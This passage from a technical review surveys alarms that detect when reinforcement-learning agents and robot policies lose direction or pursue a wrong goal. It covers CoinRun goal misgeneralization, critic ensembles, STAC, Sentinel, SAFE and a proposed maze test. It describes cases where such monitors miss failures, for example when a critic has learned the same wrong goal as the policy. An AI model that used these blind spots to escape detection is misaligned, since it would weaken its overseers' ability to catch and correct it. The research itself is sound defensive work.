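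Shift detectors can still give early warning of changes that are likely to cause trouble. Haider and colleagues applied increasingly strong forces to the arm in Reacher, and the dynamics ensemble detected the force well at levels that reduced the reward only slightly. But the experiment compared separate sets of episodes with different forces, so it doesn't show that the alarm comes before the failure within an episode.

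An agent can also lose direction when its states are familiar and the dynamics haven't changed, like the Breakout agent that kept bouncing its ball through empty space. If every state and transition in a loop is familiar, detectors based on distance, density or reconstruction error should not flag it, and the dynamics ensemble should predict every step correctly. Time-series features might reveal the repetition, but only if the window covers most of the loop, which may last much longer than ten steps, and the normal recordings contain few similar patterns.

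## Which signal raises the alarm, and how early

An operator can also monitor the policy's action probabilities, which requires neither a critic nor a separate detector. An agent that has stopped pursuing a goal might have no strong preference among its actions, in which case the probabilities would spread out. Three studies compared such signals with others by handing control to a more reliable policy whenever an alarm went off.

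### Uncertainty in the policy's output

The usual measure of spread is *entropy*,

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Entropy is 0 when the policy is certain to choose one action. With CoinRun's 15 actions it can reach about 2.7, when all of them are equally likely. Simpler measures are the highest action probability and the margin between the two highest. For three actions, they compare like this:

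| Action probabilities | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The policy in the bottom row is the least certain by entropy, but the policy in the middle row is the least certain by margin. Both have the same highest probability.

Another option is the probability of the action the agent sampled. This measure is noisy because a confident policy sometimes samples an unlikely action. With the probabilities in the top row and an alarm threshold of 0.2, one step in ten would trigger a false alarm.

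An operator can also use the *logits*, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 5, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −2 and −2. The highest logit is therefore a separate signal. It may fall while the probabilities stay the same if an unfamiliar image activates the network only weakly.

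None of these measures directly detects loss of direction. Entropy can be high because the choice of action doesn't matter, for instance when the agent can jump now or one step later with the same result. PPO training often adds a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration, and this bonus spreads the action probabilities further wherever the choice has little effect on reward.

A lost agent can also have very low entropy. Suppose an agent paces between two squares because its policy moves right from one and left from the other, each with probability 0.99. The agent takes about 100 steps on average before it does anything else. If the remaining probability goes to a single action, the entropy is only 0.06 nats, so an alarm on high entropy would not go off. High entropy is more likely to accompany dithering and random wandering than tight loops.

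With several separately trained policies, an evaluator can measure how much their action probabilities differ. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each policy $\pi_i$ from the average $\bar\pi$, added up over the policies:

$$U_\pi(s) = \sum_i \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

If one policy always passes an obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right, each has an entropy of 0, but the divergence between them is 1.39. If both choose a side at random with equal probability, each has an entropy of 0.69 and the divergence is 0.

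### Three signals in video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a policy ensemble, a value ensemble and a detector of unfamiliar states on one task. The agent, Pensieve, chooses the resolution of a streamed video by picking one of six bitrates for each segment of about four seconds. The score rewards a high bitrate and penalizes pauses and changes in bitrate. When a signal raised the alarm, the system switched to Buffer-Based, a simple rule that works well on many networks.

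| Signal | What it compares | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | Recent network speeds with those in the training data | Under 8 seconds |
| Policy ensemble | Action probabilities of five agents that started from different weights | About 8 hours per agent |
| Value ensemble | Estimates of five critics that started from different weights and trained on one agent's experience | About 4 hours per critic |

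Once trained, each signal took 4 milliseconds or less per decision, so running costs were not a concern.

To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds of the two ensembles so that the system's score on familiar data matched its score with novelty detection. All three versions then scored higher than Buffer-Based but, because of false alarms, lower than Pensieve without an alarm.

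Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network speeds. Two were recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four were generated from different probability distributions. Training on one set and testing on another gives 30 mismatched pairs. On most of these pairs, Pensieve without an alarm did worse than Buffer-Based, and on some it did worse than picking bitrates at random. The researchers rescaled the results so that random choice scores 0 and Buffer-Based scores 1.

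All three signals improved on plain Pensieve in the worst case, the mean and the median. Novelty detection had the highest worst-case score and the highest mean. The value ensemble had the best single result, probably because it let Pensieve continue on unfamiliar data when the critics agreed, whereas novelty detection switched away from anything unfamiliar. The policy ensemble had a much lower worst-case score than the other two, and its mean was below 0, which is worse than choosing at random.

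The policy ensemble had a low mean but a slightly better median than the other two. A minority of very bad results, which the rescaling can magnify, must have pulled the mean down. For example, if 29 pairs scored 0.9 and one scored −30, the mean would be −0.13. A policy ensemble seems to work about as well as the others on a typical pair but sometimes fails badly, which is a serious flaw in an alarm meant to prevent disasters.

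Rotman and colleagues conjecture that good policies can differ even on familiar data. Five agents that start from different weights may each learn a different way to stream video well. Their action probabilities then diverge during normal operation, so the calibration must set a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms. With that threshold, even a lot of disagreement on unfamiliar data may not trigger the alarm. The value ensemble avoids this problem because all five critics predict the returns of the same policy, for which each state has only one correct value.

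The conjecture is plausible, and it fits the finding that simulated humanoids each learned their own way to balance. But Rotman and colleagues did not report how much their five policies diverged on familiar data, which would have tested it directly.

The way they measured disagreement may also have affected the results. At each step, they discarded the two outputs furthest from the average and measured disagreement among the other three. This protects against a badly trained network, but it can hide a real split. If three policies are certain to choose one bitrate and two are certain to choose another, the two minority outputs are discarded and the measured disagreement is 0.

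The alarm also responded to the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, not to its level. Disagreement that stays at 3 has a variance of 0, while a single spike to 3 among values of 0.1 has a variance of about 1.3. So an agent stuck in one unfamiliar place could produce high but steady disagreement and never trigger this alarm.

The final scores depend on the fallback rule as well as the signal, and they don't measure how early each alarm went off. Video streaming also has no obvious equivalent of wandering or looping. An agent that chooses bitrates too high for the network may be pursuing quality consistently.

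### Asking for help in CoinRun

The CoinRun experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* gives more information about timing. It used a "weak" agent, trained with PPO on ordinary levels, and an "expert" agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played random-coin levels, and whenever a signal crossed its threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step. Each method ran on 1,000 levels.

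The five policy-based signals were the policy's entropy, its highest action probability, its highest logit, and the probability and logit of the action the agent sampled. Each threshold was a percentile of the signal's values in ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest action probability was below the 20th percentile.

A threshold that flagged 20 per cent of steps in ordinary levels also flagged about 20 per cent in the altered ones, and the same held for other percentiles. Moving the coin did not make the policy less certain overall, so an operator who monitored only the alarm rate would have noticed nothing unusual.

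The weak agent scored higher with help triggered by any of the five signals than it did without help, and the differences among the signals were not significant. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that differed from training.

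The researchers then tried *Deep SVDD*, which detects unfamiliar inputs. It trains a network to map normal inputs into as small a sphere as possible, then scores a new input by its distance from the centre. They applied it to the raw image and, separately, to the agent's internal representation of the image. Using the raw image barely outperformed the policy-based signals, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. Using the internal representation worked better and triggered requests for help throughout the level, but these requests did not correlate with the appearance of a misplaced coin.

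Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly outperformed all the policy-based signals and roughly matched the two detectors. The researchers suspect this is because more of the random requests came early, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose an agent reaches the wall after 90 steps and stays there until the limit of 1,000, and a method requests help on 20 per cent of all steps. The expert would take about 18 of the first 90 steps if the requests were random, but none if all 200 were made at the wall. If early help is more useful, comparing methods at the same overall request rate therefore favours those that spread their requests evenly.

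To see how much better well-timed requests could be, the researchers trained two reference policies directly on the altered levels. These are the networks mentioned earlier that chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's, one using the game image and the other using the weak agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert alone. Only the image-based network responded to the coin, choosing the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present.

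Even the policy that responded to the coin left the weak agent in control almost 89 per cent of the time when a coin was present, and a few well-timed requests for help were enough. These policies are not usable alarms, because they learned from the altered levels and the expert's behaviour there, but they show that the other methods did poorly because their requests were badly timed, not because useful help was unavailable.

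The experiment did not test the critic's value estimate, TD errors or disagreement among critics as alarms, although PPO had trained a critic along with the weak agent. If that critic valued the end of the level as highly as Langosco and colleagues' critic did, an alarm for low values would have stayed off there, where the policy-based alarms went off most. An alarm based on accumulated TD errors would have responded slowly if the discount factor was as high as 0.999.

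### Is an alarm at the wall too late?

The researchers regard requests at the wall as a failure, since an effective alarm should detect the misplaced coin immediately. They are right if the alarm is meant to prevent the wrong choice. But the same alarm might be well timed for detecting loss of direction, because an agent that runs past the coin is still heading somewhere until it reaches the wall.

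Consider an invented episode in which the agent passes the coin at step 50, reaches the wall at step 90 and raises the alarm at step 95:

| Purpose of the alarm | Relevant moment | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the agent from missing the coin | Step 50 | 45 steps late |
| Detect the end of purposeful movement | Step 90 | 5 steps after it |
| Bring the agent back to the coin | Any time before step 1,000 | 905 steps left |

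An alarm at step 45 would be a success for the first purpose and a false alarm for the second. A study that reports a single detection delay therefore has to specify which event the delay is measured from.

The last row also qualifies the claim that an alarm at the wall comes too late. In CoinRun, a supervisor could often walk the character back, unless it has dropped off a ledge it cannot climb. The alarm would come too late in tasks where the mistake is irreversible.

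The expert controlled only one step per request, which made recovery harder than it needed to be. If the expert moved the character left and the weak agent moved it right, the character would get away from the wall only if the expert took more than half of the steps. Once the wall was out of view, the weak agent might become confident again, stop asking for help and run back. The poor result at the wall may therefore be partly due to the kind of help rather than the timing of the alarm. The researchers suggest longer periods of help as future work.

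It is less certain whether the alarm marks a change from purposeful to aimless behaviour. The researchers suggest that the requests may occur because the agent notices that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. But the agent in the earlier CoinRun experiments had no memory. If the weak agent's network was similar, it could respond to a wall without a coin but not to the time it had spent there.

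The alarm may also have a less interesting explanation. A bare wall never appeared in training, so the action probabilities there are extrapolations and may be spread out for no particular reason. Or the policy may be uncertain at the wall even in ordinary levels. The thresholds come from those entire levels, and the paper doesn't report where in them the agent would have asked for help. If it would have asked mostly at the wall in those levels too, the alarm would be normal at the end of a level.

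Entropy can also be misleading because several of CoinRun's 15 actions move the character to the right, for instance with or without a jump. A policy that divides its probability equally among three of these has an entropy of 1.10, even though it always chooses to go right. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability, using one action for each, has an entropy of only 0.69. At a wall, where none of the three actions can move the character forward, high entropy could therefore mean that the agent is still choosing to go right. Adding up the probabilities of actions with the same direction before computing the entropy would fix this, giving 0 for the first policy and 0.69 for the second.

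Langosco and colleagues' experiment with a permeable wall supports this alternative. Their agent walked through every time, and an agent that would continue to the right if it could is blocked rather than lost. An evaluator could test the weak agent in the same way, by recording its action probabilities at an ordinary bare wall and then making the wall permeable. If the agent walked through despite the high entropy of those probabilities, the alarm at the wall would not have marked a loss of direction.

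The agent's behaviour after the alarm would also help show whether it has lost direction. If it keeps pushing against the wall, that suggests it is still pursuing a goal but is blocked. If it turns round, paces and stops, that suggests the goal no longer guides it. The published results include where the requests occurred but not what the agent did afterwards. They show that the alarm comes after the mistake, but it is still only a hypothesis that the alarm detects the start of aimless behaviour.

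### Nineteen environments

Random requests might have done well in one altered game only because of something peculiar to that game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments with a benchmark called YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". As before, a "novice" agent and an expert share one body, and a *coordination policy* decides at each step which of them acts. The published paper, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls the setting YRC-0 because the novice never interacts with the expert during training.

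| Suite | Environments | Change between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (navigation in grids) | 3 | Larger grids or wider gaps |
| Procgen (video games) | 11 | Easy levels to hard levels |
| CLIPort (robot arm that follows instructions) | 5 | New shapes and colours of objects |

These changes mostly make the task harder or less familiar without changing the goal. Failures are therefore more likely to be capability failures than in the levels with misplaced coins, so the benchmark is more relevant to loss of direction. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that wanders from one that dies quickly.

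The benchmark charges for help. On each step where the expert acts, the reward is

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R},$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the environment's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ sets the price. Suppose the expert typically earns 10 in 100 steps, so $\bar{R}$ is 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an episode in which the expert acts for 40 steps costs 2. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero on average. The final score is the area under the curve of total reward against $\alpha$. It measures how well the novice and expert do together over a range of prices, and is unrelated to AUROC.

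Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 coordination policies. Three methods used fixed rules (always use the expert, never use it, or toss a fair coin), and another used the expert with a tuned probability. Five used thresholds on the novice's highest logit, highest probability, margin, entropy or *energy*, a measure that combines all the logits. Seven were versions of Deep SVDD that took different combinations of the raw observation, the novice's internal features and its action probabilities as input. The other seven were reference policies trained with reinforcement learning in the test environment, like those in the CoinRun study.

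Setting a threshold was difficult because the methods had no access to the test environment or the expert, so the researchers simulated the situation in the training environment. They trained a deliberately weak novice, used the normal novice as the expert, and picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. Together, the methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did better than more sophisticated methods in several. The policy-based thresholds significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly in the video games and robot tasks, though Deep SVDD had done slightly better in the levels with misplaced coins. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple measures are often enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour and not the environment's appearance.

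That comparison may underrate detectors of unfamiliar inputs, since Deep SVDD was the only one in the benchmark and ran with its default settings. An appendix also states that the coordination policy hands control to the expert when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would request help in the most familiar states. This is probably a slip, since the main text describes the opposite rule, but anyone who relies on the result should check the code.

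In three environments, some threshold methods came close to the reference policies. In DoorKey, one of the three, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The novice trained in 5-by-5 grids and was tested in 8-by-8 grids, where an agent seems likely to wander. An alarm based on the highest logit matched the reference policy there. In LavaGap, where a wrong step into lava ends the episode, the margin was among the best signals. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to a sharp rise in uncertainty near the lava. Such a rise would be a useful warning of danger, but not evidence that the agent had lost direction.

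The robot tasks were much harder. On the box-packing task, the best threshold method scored 0.73, while the worst reference policy scored 0.83. On the other four, the reference policies were ahead by at least 21 to 40 per cent.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the gap. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test environment helped little in most environments, though CoinRun was an exception. Replacing the thresholds with trained coordination policies helped substantially in 10 of the 19. Asking for help whenever one number crosses a threshold may be too crude a rule, however well the operator chooses the threshold.

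In 15 of the 19 environments, reference policies that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Similarly, in CoinRun, a policy restricted to the agent's features did not respond to the coin. Training an agent only to perform a task does little to make it represent the information needed to decide when to ask for help.

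As in the CoinRun study, none of the benchmark's methods used the novice's value estimate, its TD errors or disagreement among several critics. The benchmark also scored only rewards and the penalty for using help, not the timing of help requests. Of the three comparisons, only the video-streaming comparison included a signal from critics, and it did not involve agents that lose direction.

### What happens after the alarm

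*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares methods that let an agent consult an existing controller while it is still learning. One method, IBRL, uses the critic to choose between the agent's action and the expert's. When the expert was about as good as the agent could become without help, IBRL did worse than ordinary training without an expert. The paper calls this a "critic blind spot". The result concerns training rather than alarms after deployment, but it is a reason not to assume that a critic's estimates will show when the agent should hand over control.

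A good alarm may also achieve little if the fallback is poor. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), an agent controlled a simulated body and could switch to specialist policies trained for a torso three or five times as heavy as normal. A detector compared each situation with the familiar ones and either activated a specialist or kept the normal policy. The researchers then introduced changes that no specialist had trained for:

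| Change | Score with the normal policy | Score with switching | How often a specialist took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso twice as heavy | 40.1 | 35.9 | 70.2% |
| Gearing reduced to 0.3 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 54.3% |
| Friction reduced to 0.2 | 934.9 | 926.9 | 1.1% |
| Damping doubled | 975.5 | 972.8 | 0.4% |

The detector mostly left the normal policy in control where that policy did well and often activated a specialist where it did badly. With only four changes, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it is what an operator would want from an alarm. Even with a torso twice as heavy, the change most similar to their training, the specialists did no better than the normal policy, so anyone who judged the detector only by the final score would have concluded that it was useless.

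## Combining internal and behavioural measures to classify episodes

An agent's path does not reveal what its networks predicted along the way, and a value estimate does not reveal whether the agent is getting anywhere. The two kinds of measure also differ in what they require and in how they go wrong:

| | Measures of behaviour | Signals from the agent's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Positions and actions, or a video | The policy's outputs, its internal features or a critic |
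| Cost | Very low for revisits and net progress, high for tests that compare many goals | Very low for an existing critic, hours of training for each extra one |
| Timing | Only after a stretch of aimless movement | Anywhere from the first bad step to never |
| Known goal | Necessary for path efficiency, unnecessary for revisits and net progress | Unnecessary, but a critic's estimate reflects whatever goal it learned |
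| Typical false alarms | Detours, waiting, a search for a missing target | Unfamiliar scenery, misread images, danger |
| Typical misses | Loops longer than the measuring window | Stalls at a high value, errors that all critics share |

Behavioural measures can detect a problem sooner than internal signals. A revisit counter with a 50-step window should detect a tight loop within about 50 steps, but accumulated TD errors can take hundreds of steps to reveal the same loop if the discount factor is high. The internal signal is faster only if the critic has already learned that similar situations go badly, so that its value estimate falls at once.

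### Four kinds of episode

The next table gives the expected readings for an agent in a new level of a task with one reward at the end. These predictions are based on the arguments and experiments described so far, but no experiment has measured all the readings together. The predictions apply until the agent reaches whatever it is heading for. An asterisk marks an ambiguous cell.

| Episode | Behaviour score | Value estimate | Accumulated TD error | Critic disagreement |
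|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Purposeful | Rises | Near zero | Low in familiar-looking levels, high in strange ones* |
| Wrong goal pursued well | Purposeful | Rises if the critic learned the same wrong goal, otherwise may fall* | Near zero if the critic learned the same wrong goal, otherwise negative* | Low if the critics share the wrong goal, otherwise high* |
| Lost, with an internal alarm | Aimless | Collapses, or levels off for a long time | Clearly negative | High if the agent has strayed into unfamiliar states, otherwise low* |
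| Lost, without an internal alarm | Aimless, though a tight loop can look purposeful* | Levels off, or was low from the start | Slightly negative, above the alarm threshold | Low |

If the critic has learned the same wrong goal as the policy, the top two rows can be identical in every column, and only the true reward or a test against a list of candidate goals can distinguish them. If the critic has learned a different goal from the policy, its value estimate may fall while the agent moves purposefully, as happened when Langosco and colleagues' agent walked through the end wall.

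Only the behaviour column clearly distinguishes the bottom row from a success. A plateau in the value estimate can be seen in principle, but at a high discount factor it looks much like steady progress. An operator should therefore treat a clearly aimless agent as lost, whatever its critic predicts.

The disagreement column is ambiguous almost everywhere because critics disagree about observations they have not seen, whether or not their predictions are wrong. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, tested this with ensembles of five critics that predict safety costs instead of reward. They kept 15 trained policies fixed and trained new critics on recordings that left out the fifth of observations with the largest overall magnitude. Disagreement among these critics identified the omitted observations with an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.585 for critics trained on the same number of randomly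 chosen steps. But disagreement among the original critics identified the largest tenth of prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.520, about chance.

One reason may be that all five critics learned from the same targets, so they could share errors that disagreement does not reveal, a limitation that *CARE-VI* (2026) also notes. When Hou and colleagues trained critics directly on the costs that followed each step, leaving out the same region improved the match between disagreement and error. Critics that predict reward may behave differently, but these results are a reason not to read low disagreement as a sign that the value estimate is correct.

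Another ambiguity arises once the agent reaches the place it was heading for. *CoinRun* (2023), the paper that introduced the ACE agent, shows a level in which a standard agent stays stuck while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. The standard agent's behaviour score would change from purposeful to aimless when it gets stuck. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of all levels, hardly more often than a baseline agent (55.50 per cent), so many of its successes were probably accidental.

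### Erratic robots and stalled robots

Researchers who build failure alarms for robots have compared internal and behavioural signals on the same episodes. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, which runs one detector of each kind in parallel. The robots use diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and plan a short sequence of actions at a time.

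The internal detector, STAC, comes from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. At each planning step, it compares a batch of possible plans with the previous batch and adds the difference to a running total. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total.

The behavioural detector is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video. It receives footage of the robot, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the robot as failing or not failing. It requires the goal to be specified but doesn't need access to the policy.

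In one simulated task, two mobile robot arms had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91 per cent of familiar episodes but only 41 per cent of those with unfamiliar box sizes. Agia and colleagues set the thresholds on 50 familiar episodes and then tested the detectors on the unfamiliar boxes:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to recorded states | 100% | 0% |
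| Spread of the policy's outputs | 28% | 100% |
| STAC | 99% | 93% |
| Video (GPT-4o) | 69% | 95% |
| Sentinel (STAC or video) | 100% | 90% |

The similarity detector flagged every episode, including all the successful ones, with each of the three image encoders tested. This is the clearest evidence so far that a method for detecting unfamiliar states can be useless for detecting failure.

STAC did much worse on changes that mostly caused the robot to stall, drift or carry out the wrong plan consistently. It caught only 44 per cent of those failures, because a robot that plans the same useless movement at every step is consistent. Adding the video detector raised detection to 93 per cent but also increased the false positive rate by 7 per cent.

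On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and the video detector caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The sample is small, but the results agree with the simulations. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help.

Sentinel's two failure categories do not match the distinction between a lost agent and a misdirected one. *Erratic failures* include dithering, which is one way an agent can lose direction. *Task progression failures* include both a robot that stalls and a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel detects that something is wrong, but an evaluator would have to examine the footage to tell whether the agent is lost or misdirected.

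### Thresholds that change during an episode

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successes. It computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the usual range for that moment of a successful episode. The threshold at step $t$ is

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score at that step and $h_t$ is a margin. The margin is wide enough that at most a chosen share of successful episodes should cross the threshold at any point, provided new successes resemble the recorded ones.

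A changing threshold matters most for a total that grows even in successful episodes. In a hypothetical example, successful episodes last 100 steps and add 1 to the total at each step, and the fixed threshold is 110. An episode that goes wrong after step 20 and then adds 2 per step reaches the fixed threshold at step 65. A threshold set 10 per cent above the normal total for each step would flag it at step 23. Accumulated TD errors are less affected because they should average about zero in successful episodes, but their spread still grows with time.

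Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks and two real tasks with towels. In some simulated episodes, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through. Their most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. The score is high when an observation produces unusually large noise. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. With the best score chosen for each setting, accuracy was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. An operator who had to choose one score in advance would probably do worse.

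STAC was less practical in Xu and colleagues' tests than in Agia and colleagues' tests. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and it usually raised the alarm only after a successful episode would have ended. Xu and colleagues used STAC's fixed threshold and left out Sentinel's video detector, so they did not test Sentinel as a whole.

Most detectors with thresholds set on familiar episodes became less reliable when the real robot started from an unfamiliar situation, such as a crumpled towel. Some flagged nearly every episode. Xu and colleagues found that even the successful episodes were often slow and jerky in these conditions. Setting thresholds on successful episodes from the new situation helped, but an operator often has no such recordings when an agent first enters a new environment.

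Combining signals does not always help either. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports results for a difficult sorting task:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations (RND-OE) | 92% | 26% |
| Uncertain actions (ACE) | 76% | 54% |
| STAC | 9% | 86% |
| Combined detector (FIPER) | 75% | 57% |

FIPER did hardly better than the action-based detector alone. Sentinel gained more because its detectors missed different failures and each gave few false alarms.

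### Predictors trained on past failures

An evaluator who has recorded failures can train a network to recognise them. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It trains a small network to compute a failure score from the VLA's internal features, using only one label per episode, success or failure.

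The researchers tested SAFE on tasks that were not in the failure detector's training data. Averaged over four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, the better version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method, which measured distances between internal features. For OpenVLA, one of the models, simple measures of uncertainty in the policy's outputs scored between 0.50 and 0.54, hardly better than chance. SAFE added less than a millisecond per decision. On a real robot, it flagged one episode after the arm froze and another when an object slipped from the gripper, but the researchers did not report separate results by type of failure.

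Episode length may have affected some of these results. In LIBERO, the benchmark in three of the four combinations, an episode ends as soon as the task succeeds, so failed episodes run until the time limit. The version of SAFE with the highest average adds a positive amount to its score at every step, and the AUROC uses the highest score in the episode. A detector that only counted steps could therefore also separate failures from successes.

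Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, avoided this by scoring episodes only up to the length of the shortest one for the same task. In their tests, this version of SAFE scored 0.68 for the VLA π0-FAST, down from 0.80 in the original paper, and 0.80 for another VLA, π0, up from 0.73. The two papers also divided the tasks differently, so the changes do not measure the effect of episode length alone.

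Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also showed how failure prediction relates to the value estimate. They score a predictor $f$ at step $t$ by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(h_t^i) - y^i\big)^2,$$

where $h_t^i$ is the history of episode $i$ up to that step and $y^i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the episode succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The predictor with the lowest expected score outputs the true probability of success given the history, which is the policy's value if success earns a reward of 1 and nothing else does.

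In theory, the best predictor of failure is a value estimate that takes the whole history into account and describes the policy in the environment where it now runs. The critics in the CoinRun experiments met neither condition, because they had no memory and learned from different levels. Even a perfect value estimate would fall to zero both for an agent that will never recover its direction and for one that will never give up its wrong goal. Better value estimates therefore improve failure detection, but the evaluator still needs the agent's path to tell these two cases apart.

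To train such a predictor, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used a TD method. For an episode of $T$ steps, the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2.$$

Training moves each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual outcome. If the prediction drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when a robot loses its grip, training lowers the prediction for the moment before the grip failed.

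In all five comparisons on new tasks, TD training improved the AUROC of a recurrent network that read only the policy's action outputs. The largest gain was from 0.54 to 0.70. Fixed formulas applied to those outputs, such as average entropy, scored between 0.40 and 0.63. The outputs contain information about coming failure, but extracting it required training on labelled episodes. However, TD training made a version of SAFE without memory less accurate at ranking episodes in all six comparisons.

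Several other systems also add separate monitors to a policy. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) trains a recurrent network on a finished policy's simulated successes and failures to predict whether the policy will fail within the next 20 steps. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for the current image with a prediction of the proposed action's outcome. *SentryVLA* (2026) monitors uncertainty about the next action and distances in the policy's internal features. *LG-VLN* (2026), a navigation system, relies more on behaviour. When it detects a persistent loss of progress, it abandons the current waypoint and looks around for a better one.

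### A test for a maze agent

No published study appears to have tested both a critic's value estimate and disagreement among critics on episodes sorted into successful, misdirected and lost. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* has the closest setting, but it used the policy's outputs and a detector of unfamiliar inputs rather than critics. Eysenbach and colleagues used an ensemble of critics to interrupt agents, including in a grid, but they measured resets and reward. The robot studies divide episodes only into successes and failures.

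A maze would suit such a test because the evaluator can list the plausible goals. In one of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse has to find cheese, and the substitute goal is a dish. An evaluator could train agents in mazes where the cheese lies on the dish, then test them in mazes where the two are apart. The evaluator would also make some test mazes larger or give them unfamiliar walls, to produce lost agents as well. Besides the agent's own critic, the evaluator would train five separate critics on the same episodes.

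The labels would have to come from the path alone. An episode would count as a success if the agent took a reasonably direct route to the cheese, as wrong-goal if it took one to the dish or another plausible target, and as lost if no target on the list explained its movements. Each episode needs its own label because the same agent can head for different targets in different mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which went to the cheese in some mazes and, in others, to the corner where the cheese had been during training.

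*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that even an agent acting at random usually reached a goal object before the episode timed out, so reaching an object is not enough to label an episode. A random agent would therefore be a useful control. It has no goal, so the labelling rule should classify nearly all of its episodes as lost.

Simple rules can approximate human judgement. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) sorted the failures of agents that search a building for an object. One rule recorded a "plateau" if the agent collided more than 50 times before reaching two new places. The rules agreed with manual labels more than 80 per cent of the time, which is good enough for describing failures but rather low for testing detectors. Suppose the agent is lost in 20 of 100 episodes, and one label in five is wrong both for those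 episodes and for the other 80. The labels would then mark 32 episodes as lost, only 16 of them correctly, and a perfect detector would appear to miss half of the lost episodes. People who cannot see the value estimates should therefore check the labels, and the evaluator should set aside the doubtful cases.

The evaluator would set the thresholds for all detectors, including the behavioural ones, on successful episodes in familiar mazes, for instance so that each detector flags 5 per cent of those episodes. This would make the detection delays comparable. The share of successful episodes that each detector flags in the new mazes would then show how badly unfamiliarity affects it.

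Each detector would output a score for the last 20 steps, such as the fall in the value estimate, the sum of the TD errors, the average disagreement or the number of revisits. To measure the timing of alarms, the labellers would also mark where the agent lost direction. An alarm before that point may be an early warning or a false alarm that happened to come at the right time. Counting alarms at the same steps of purposeful episodes would show how often they occur when the agent has not lost direction.

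This matched-time comparison is harder in mazes because successful episodes end when the agent reaches the cheese. By step 300, almost all the remaining agents may be lost or waiting at the dish. The evaluator should therefore compare only steps that enough episodes of each kind reach. Ideally, the evaluator would also run several separately trained agents in each maze, to compare lost and purposeful agents in the same surroundings.

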